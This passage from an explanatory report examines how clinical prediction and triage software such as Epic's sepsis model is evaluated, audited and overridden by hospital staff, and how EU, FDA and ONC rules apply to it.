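| Dutta and colleagues | Second, retrained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not retrained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems, and at the same sensitivity a larger share of its alerts were correct. Even so, between 74% and 89% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis.

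Comparing the new AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading because the older test covered admitted patients, whereas the new ones include people who visited the emergency department and went home. Those people rarely have sepsis and are easy to tell apart from the very ill. They made up 68% of visits in the data from Dutta and colleagues. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75.

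Performance also depended on the hospital, as it did for models of waiting times. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts. The test at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model's scores are unreliable without one.

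A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues judged the same predictions by three standard definitions, the share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common early step when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's measured accuracy therefore comes from signs that a doctor is already worried.

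Tuttle and colleagues question the usual way of evaluating sepsis prediction models. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only the highest score from a patient's whole stay. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. That method depends on knowing who will develop sepsis and when, which ward staff don't know. When the researchers instead tested each hour whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when they counted whole stays.

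Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient after the first one. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. The researchers think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. If a patient triggered a false alarm at noon and developed sepsis at 7 p.m., staff would receive no further alert in between. Muting spares nurses repeated warnings, but hospitals should test the alerts with muting switched on, since that is how staff will receive them.

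These studies can't show whether the alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them, so a correct alert would count as a false alarm if nobody treated the patient. An alert could also count as a success if it prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient without an infection. The overall rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this second error was not common.

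The old model stayed in use after its faults were published. Epic reported that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### How often such failures occur

Case reports seldom show how common a fault is. The Watson slides, for example, mention "multiple examples" of unsafe advice, but readers can't tell whether such advice was common or rare without knowing how many recommendations the specialists checked.

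The number of published cases is no better guide to how common serious faults are, because it depends on who can check the systems. The Edinburgh researchers could test a national formula on their own patients, the Michigan team had its hospital's records, and STAT had leaked slides. A small clinic that buys scheduling software may have no one with the time or data to check it. Five cases would become public if five systems had serious faults and outsiders found them all, or if 50 did and outsiders found one in ten.

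Reports of faults seldom measure harm. The Michigan researchers counted the patients the model missed, but staff may have recognised and treated many of them without an alert. Conversely, the lack of reported deaths from Watson's advice is weak reassurance unless someone tracked what happened to the patients.

Faults can also take years to become public. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its model, and the letter about the liver score appeared five years after the scheme began. Software installed in 2025 could therefore have a serious fault that nobody reports until 2028 or later.

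## Auditing recommendations and recording overrides

A hospital can find many faults itself by auditing the software both before and after it is used with patients. A sensible audit starts with a test on records of the hospital's own past patients, followed by a trial in silent mode and a limited release. Once the software is in full use, the hospital continues to check it regularly and has a written condition for switching it off.

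### From past patients to full use

A hospital that wants a triage program for its emergency department should first test it on its own recent visits, because accuracy often drops at a new site. The test should use only information available at triage, and the hospital should set the alert threshold before it sees the results. If the department has 200 visits a day and 1.3% of its patients go to intensive care, the rate in the Californian hospitals, 50 days of records contain about 130 intensive care patients, enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity. Estimates for small groups require far more data. If 4.4% of patients are Asian, as in the Boston database, the hospital needs about 175,000 visits, or nearly two and a half years of records, to include 100 Asian patients who went to intensive care. If the program is an LLM, the hospital should also run a counterfactual audit at this stage.

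Silent mode reveals faults that can't be found in old records, such as laboratory results that reach the software an hour late, or a field that staff now fill in differently, as happened in Zurich. Six weeks in silent mode would cover about 110 intensive care patients. The hospital should keep the results for comparison, because silent mode is the last chance to measure the program's accuracy before the program affects care.

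In a limited release, only staff on one ward or some shifts see the recommendations. The hospital can check whether alerts reach someone able to act on them and how long each takes to handle. A senior clinician should review serious disagreements within a day or so, while people still remember the patient.

Once the program is in full use, the hospital should check calibration and errors regularly, both overall and for each patient group. For example, if 500 patients have predicted risks of about 10%, roughly 50 should become critically ill, and the number would seldom exceed 63 by chance. If 70 become critically ill, the program probably underestimates their risk. If the hospital checks 20 groups each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it can expect about one false alarm a month, so it should see whether a small gap persists before acting on it.

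The condition for switching the program off should be written down before launch, because staff who have come to depend on software will find reasons to keep it. One possible rule is to stop if the program misses more than 34% of intensive care patients in two consecutive months, since the Californian nurses missed 34% of critically ill patients. A program with a true miss rate of 25% would exceed that limit by chance in about one month in 30, but almost never twice in a row. A sudden, dangerous fault needs a faster rule. NHS Blood and Transplant took eight days to remove the untested change to its liver ranking. Someone on every shift should be authorized to switch the program off, and staff should know how to work without it.

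### What to log

The checks depend on a record of each recommendation:

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The data as the software received them, with gaps | Later corrections can hide the cause of an error |
| Model version | Version, alert threshold and, for an LLM, its instructions | An update may have changed the advice |
| Recommendation | The advice, the predicted risk and the time it appeared | Advice that came too late can look like advice that staff ignored |
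| Clinician's action | Each part of the decision and its time | Clinicians often accept only part of the advice |
| Reason | A choice from a short list, with room for a comment | The patient may have refused, or no bed may have been free |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient | Nobody can otherwise judge the advice or the override |

The log helps the hospital find the causes of errors as well as count them. If the program rates the woman with low blood sugar as not urgent, the stored inputs will show that her medication list didn't mention insulin. The hospital then needs to fix its medication lists, because a better model might have made the same mistake.

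Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on US rules, recommends that hospitals also record how long each review took. A median of two seconds would suggest that staff are dismissing the advice without reading it.

### Twenty-eight errors fixed and 27 created

Suppose the log covers 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 were right. Clinicians overrode 10% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, and chose correctly in 70% of their overrides. (A clinician can override right advice and still choose correctly, because some patients have more than one suitable treatment.)

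| Recommendation | Total | Overridden | Clinician chose correctly | Clinician chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| Wrong | 100 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 91 | 39 |

By overriding recommendations, the clinicians fixed 28 errors and created 27. This left 901 correct decisions, one more than if they had followed every recommendation.

A manager could not discover this from the 13% override rate alone. Learning that 70% of the overrides were correct would mislead the manager further, because it sounds like a success. The audit also has to establish how often the software was right in the same 130 cases. The software was right in 90 and the clinicians in 91, so the overrides gained only one correct decision. At another hospital, clinicians might also override 130 recommendations, of which 80 were wrong and 50 right. With the same 70% success rate in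 both groups, they would fix 56 errors and create 15, a gain of 41 correct decisions.

Reviewers can calculate this gain from the overrides alone, since a clinician who follows the advice changes nothing. But reviewing only the overrides would miss the 60 wrong recommendations that clinicians followed, more than twice as many as they fixed. To find such errors, reviewers need to check a random sample of accepted recommendations. About 7% of accepted recommendations were wrong, so a sample of 200 would include about 14 errors.

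Even a full review of 1,000 recommendations gives only an imprecise estimate of how overrides affect accuracy. Overrides changed the result in only 55 cases, so their true effect could plausibly range from 14 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 to 16 more.

The value of overriding also depends on how accurate the software is. If 950 of the 1,000 recommendations were right and clinicians still overrode right and wrong ones at the same rates, they would fix 14 errors and create about 28. If only 800 were right, they would fix 56 and create 24. A hospital that installs a better version should therefore repeat the audit, because staff may still be overriding it as often as they did the old one.

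Every error counts equally in these totals. If the 28 corrected errors included fatal overdoses and the 27 new ones were slightly late appointments, oversight would be well worthwhile, so reviewers should also grade each error by its likely harm. The totals also compare the clinicians' decisions only with following all of the software's advice, so they don't show how many decisions the clinicians would have got right without the software.

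Few organisations publish such figures, but some are available for WISeR, an American Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether the insurer will approve a treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinician review raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved nearly 60% of the requests that the AI had not. The companies that supply the AI earn part of their pay from savings on denials, so they have an incentive to deny too many requests. The figures don't show whether the reviewers were right each time, or how many of the AI's approvals were mistakes.

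### Good results that look bad, and the reverse

Checking a prediction against what happened next works well in silent mode. After launch, software that works changes what happens next.

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients on a ward, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Staff treat all 100 early, and only 20 deteriorate. The share of apparent false alarms rises from 60% to 80% because the alert led to care that prevented 20 patients from deteriorating. A manager who looked only at that share might switch the alert off.

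A harmful prediction model can score better after it is put into use than it did before. With the invented figures for van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the model's AUC rose after the centre withdrew treatment. Calibration would have been a better warning sign, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 25% did once treatment stopped.

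Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors begin to base treatment on it, their new decisions haven't changed the outcomes it predicts. Steady calibration in this setting therefore means that the software has made no difference to those outcomes, although auditors usually find it reassuring.

A shift in calibration does not by itself show why outcomes changed. Survival might have fallen from 40% to 25% because the centre began to receive sicker patients. Retraining can also hide the shift, because a model retrained on the new records will correctly predict 25%. The hospital should therefore keep the original model running in the background and keep comparing its predictions with outcomes.

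### Hiding some recommendations at random

Hiding the software's output for some patients, chosen at random, is the most direct way to measure its effect. Suppose the ward alert flags 1,000 patients in a year and staff never see 100 of those flags. If 40% of the hidden group deteriorate and 20% of the others do, the alert almost certainly helps. The hidden group also shows how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them, which makes its records the best for retraining.

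Many clinicians will dislike withholding a warning that might save someone. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they do more good than harm, and most hospitals that install them don't know. Patients whose alerts are hidden still get the usual care. The hospital can also show every alert above a very high risk level and hide only some of those near the alert threshold, but then it won't learn whether alerts help the patients at highest risk. An ethics committee should approve the plan and decide when the withholding will end.

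Randomising patients can give an unfair comparison, because clinicians may apply what they learn from the alerts they see to patients whose alerts are hidden, as the clinical officers in Kenya may have done. Randomising wards or clinicians instead reduces this problem.

Comparing patients in the same queue can also mislead, because moving one patient forward moves others back. Suppose software brings ten patients forward by 30 minutes each, which makes ten comparison patients wait 30 minutes longer. The software then appears to save each patient an hour, although the average wait hasn't changed. A hospital can avoid this mistake by switching the software on and off for whole days at random, then comparing the waits and outcomes of all patients on the days with and without it.

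### When clinicians can really override

An override button is of little use to nurses who don't have time to check the system's recommendations. If 40 alerts arrive in a 12-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. A hospital that hasn't planned for those hours has in effect decided that nurses won't check the alerts.

The clinician also needs information that the software doesn't have. A nurse who rereads the record of the woman with low blood sugar will learn nothing new, but a finger-prick test would show the problem in a minute.

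Clinicians need to be able to use their authority to override recommendations in practice. The junior doctors in the mock intensive care unit often wanted a senior opinion, so an override policy for the night shift should name the senior person who will answer the phone. Choosing an alternative should be as easy as accepting the recommendation. If accepting a dose takes one click but rejecting it opens a form with six boxes and leaves the patient with no prescription, busy staff will tend to accept it. A short list of reasons for the override is enough, and a clinician in an emergency should be able to fill it in later.

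Finally, staff must not be penalized for overriding. They are more likely to believe this promise if managers never see individual override rates and reviewers examine accepted and overridden advice in the same way. A nurse who wrongly followed the software should face the same questions as one who wrongly rejected it. Otherwise, following it will be the safer choice for the nurse. The remedies that researchers have tested, namely warnings, explanations and training, can't replace these conditions.

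### Who can move a patient in a queue

An override in a queue affects patients the clinician may not be thinking about. Suppose a triage nurse moves a man with chest pain ahead of six others, and each of them waits 20 minutes longer. The log records this as one override. If one of the six, a woman with low blood sugar, collapses, the log will record her collapse under her own name without linking it to the override that delayed her.

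The authority to move patients is often split between several people. A triage nurse may be able to change an urgency level, while the nurse in charge decides who gets the next room. A booking clerk can swap two appointments but usually can't open another session. Before launch, the hospital should write down who may make each kind of change, including at night.

One person on each shift should also see the whole queue and be responsible for patients who lose their place. The log must store the order of the queue before and after each move, so that this person can easily find anyone whom staff have moved back two or three times. Patients who don't complain and have no relative with them are at risk of this. For appointments, the same record would show whose slots the clinic keeps double-booking.

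### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended Act. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but this minimum is too short for a yearly audit of deaths within 90 days.

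Annex III of the Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Software that recommends treatment usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for triage were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to begin. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A triage program that is also a medical device could fall into both categories, so its supplier would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

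A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys a triage program in early 2028 may therefore receive one that meets none of these duties. However, the Act as passed in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals.

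Two changes relevant to audits already apply. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 4a lets suppliers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not suffice, restrict access, and delete the data afterwards. The article does not require hospitals to check for bias.

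Appointment software mostly falls outside the Act's high-risk rules. Annex III doesn't list it, and under the 2026 amendments a system meant solely for "service efficiency" or convenience has no safety function. Because the supplier defines what the system is for, an overbooking program sold to save staff time would probably count as an efficiency tool, even if it delays someone's cancer scan. Software that a public body uses to decide who is eligible for health care is high-risk under the Act.

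### Which software the FDA reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four criteria. The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January to replace a three-week-old version. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes for suppliers how the agency interprets the law. The examples in the table come from it.

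| To escape review, the software must | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from devices | One blood glucose result | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Use accepted medical information | Symptoms, test results, guidelines | Genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Support the clinician's judgement without directing it | A ranked list of treatments | A specific order to treat |
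| Let the clinician independently review the basis of the advice | Advice with its data and validation explained | Advice for urgent decisions |

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

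Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid FDA review, but a similar program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. By the same reasoning, most emergency triage programs and sepsis alerts would need review.

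The FDA now also addresses automation bias under the fourth criterion, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). But the criterion concerns what the supplier intends clinicians to be able to do, and the experiments show that this can differ greatly from what they actually do. A cancer program could escape review by listing several treatments and explaining its data in plain language, even if most doctors took the first treatment on the list without reading further. The guidance does recommend that software point out missing data, which could help the woman with low blood sugar by flagging her missing glucose reading.

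Appointment scheduling software avoids FDA review more easily because the 2016 law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, explicitly including appointment schedules. A program that predicts no-shows and double-books the patients most likely to miss a visit therefore needs no FDA review, even if Black patients wait 30% longer as a result. The exclusion also includes population health management, so it would probably cover the program that used past costs to decide who got extra help.

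### Model information in US health records

A broader federal rule applies to health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, suppliers that include a predictive tool in such a product have had to give users 31 facts about it. These include who developed and paid for the tool, what data the developer trained it on, and which uses are out of scope. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them. Suppliers also had to manage the tool's risks.

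Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers technology that supports decisions with a prediction, classification or recommendation learned from data. The definition isn't limited to medical decisions, so it could cover a no-show model built into a health record, but it doesn't cover a scheduling program that a clinic buys separately.

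This duty still applies in early December but ends on 28 December, when a rule known as HTI-5 takes effect, according to the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both the 31 facts and the risk-management requirement. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposal to abolish 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule abolishes only 14.

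### Whether the rules should be stricter

ONC justifies removing the 31 facts by arguing that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. Compliance also costs small suppliers more per customer. A $500,000 bill comes to $1,000 per hospital for a company with 500 customers and $100,000 for one with five. Strict rules can therefore leave hospitals with fewer products.

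Critics make similar complaints about other rules. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), opponents of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it added conditions not found in the law and held back useful software. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendments only postponed the problem. The override example supports another objection, that even if a law requires that a person be able to reject the software's advice, that person may create as many errors as they fix.

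Supporters of stricter rules can reply that even if nurses never open a description of the training data, the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety can use it. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing such information, some because these committees are its real readers. Small clinics also have few ways to test software themselves, and several of the faults already described went undetected for years.

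The case for stricter rules seems strongest for scheduling. A clinic that double-books gains from fuller sessions, while some patients wait longer because of software they didn't choose. The clinic has little reason to look for the problem, and it can use the program without prior approval from a US or EU regulator. A light rule might require larger clinics to publish waiting times by patient group each year. This would need no access to the model and cost suppliers almost nothing, but measuring waits for small groups would take several years of data, and nobody has tested whether publication would shorten waits.

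Hospitals can get information from suppliers without waiting for legislation. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a clinic with three doctors may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.
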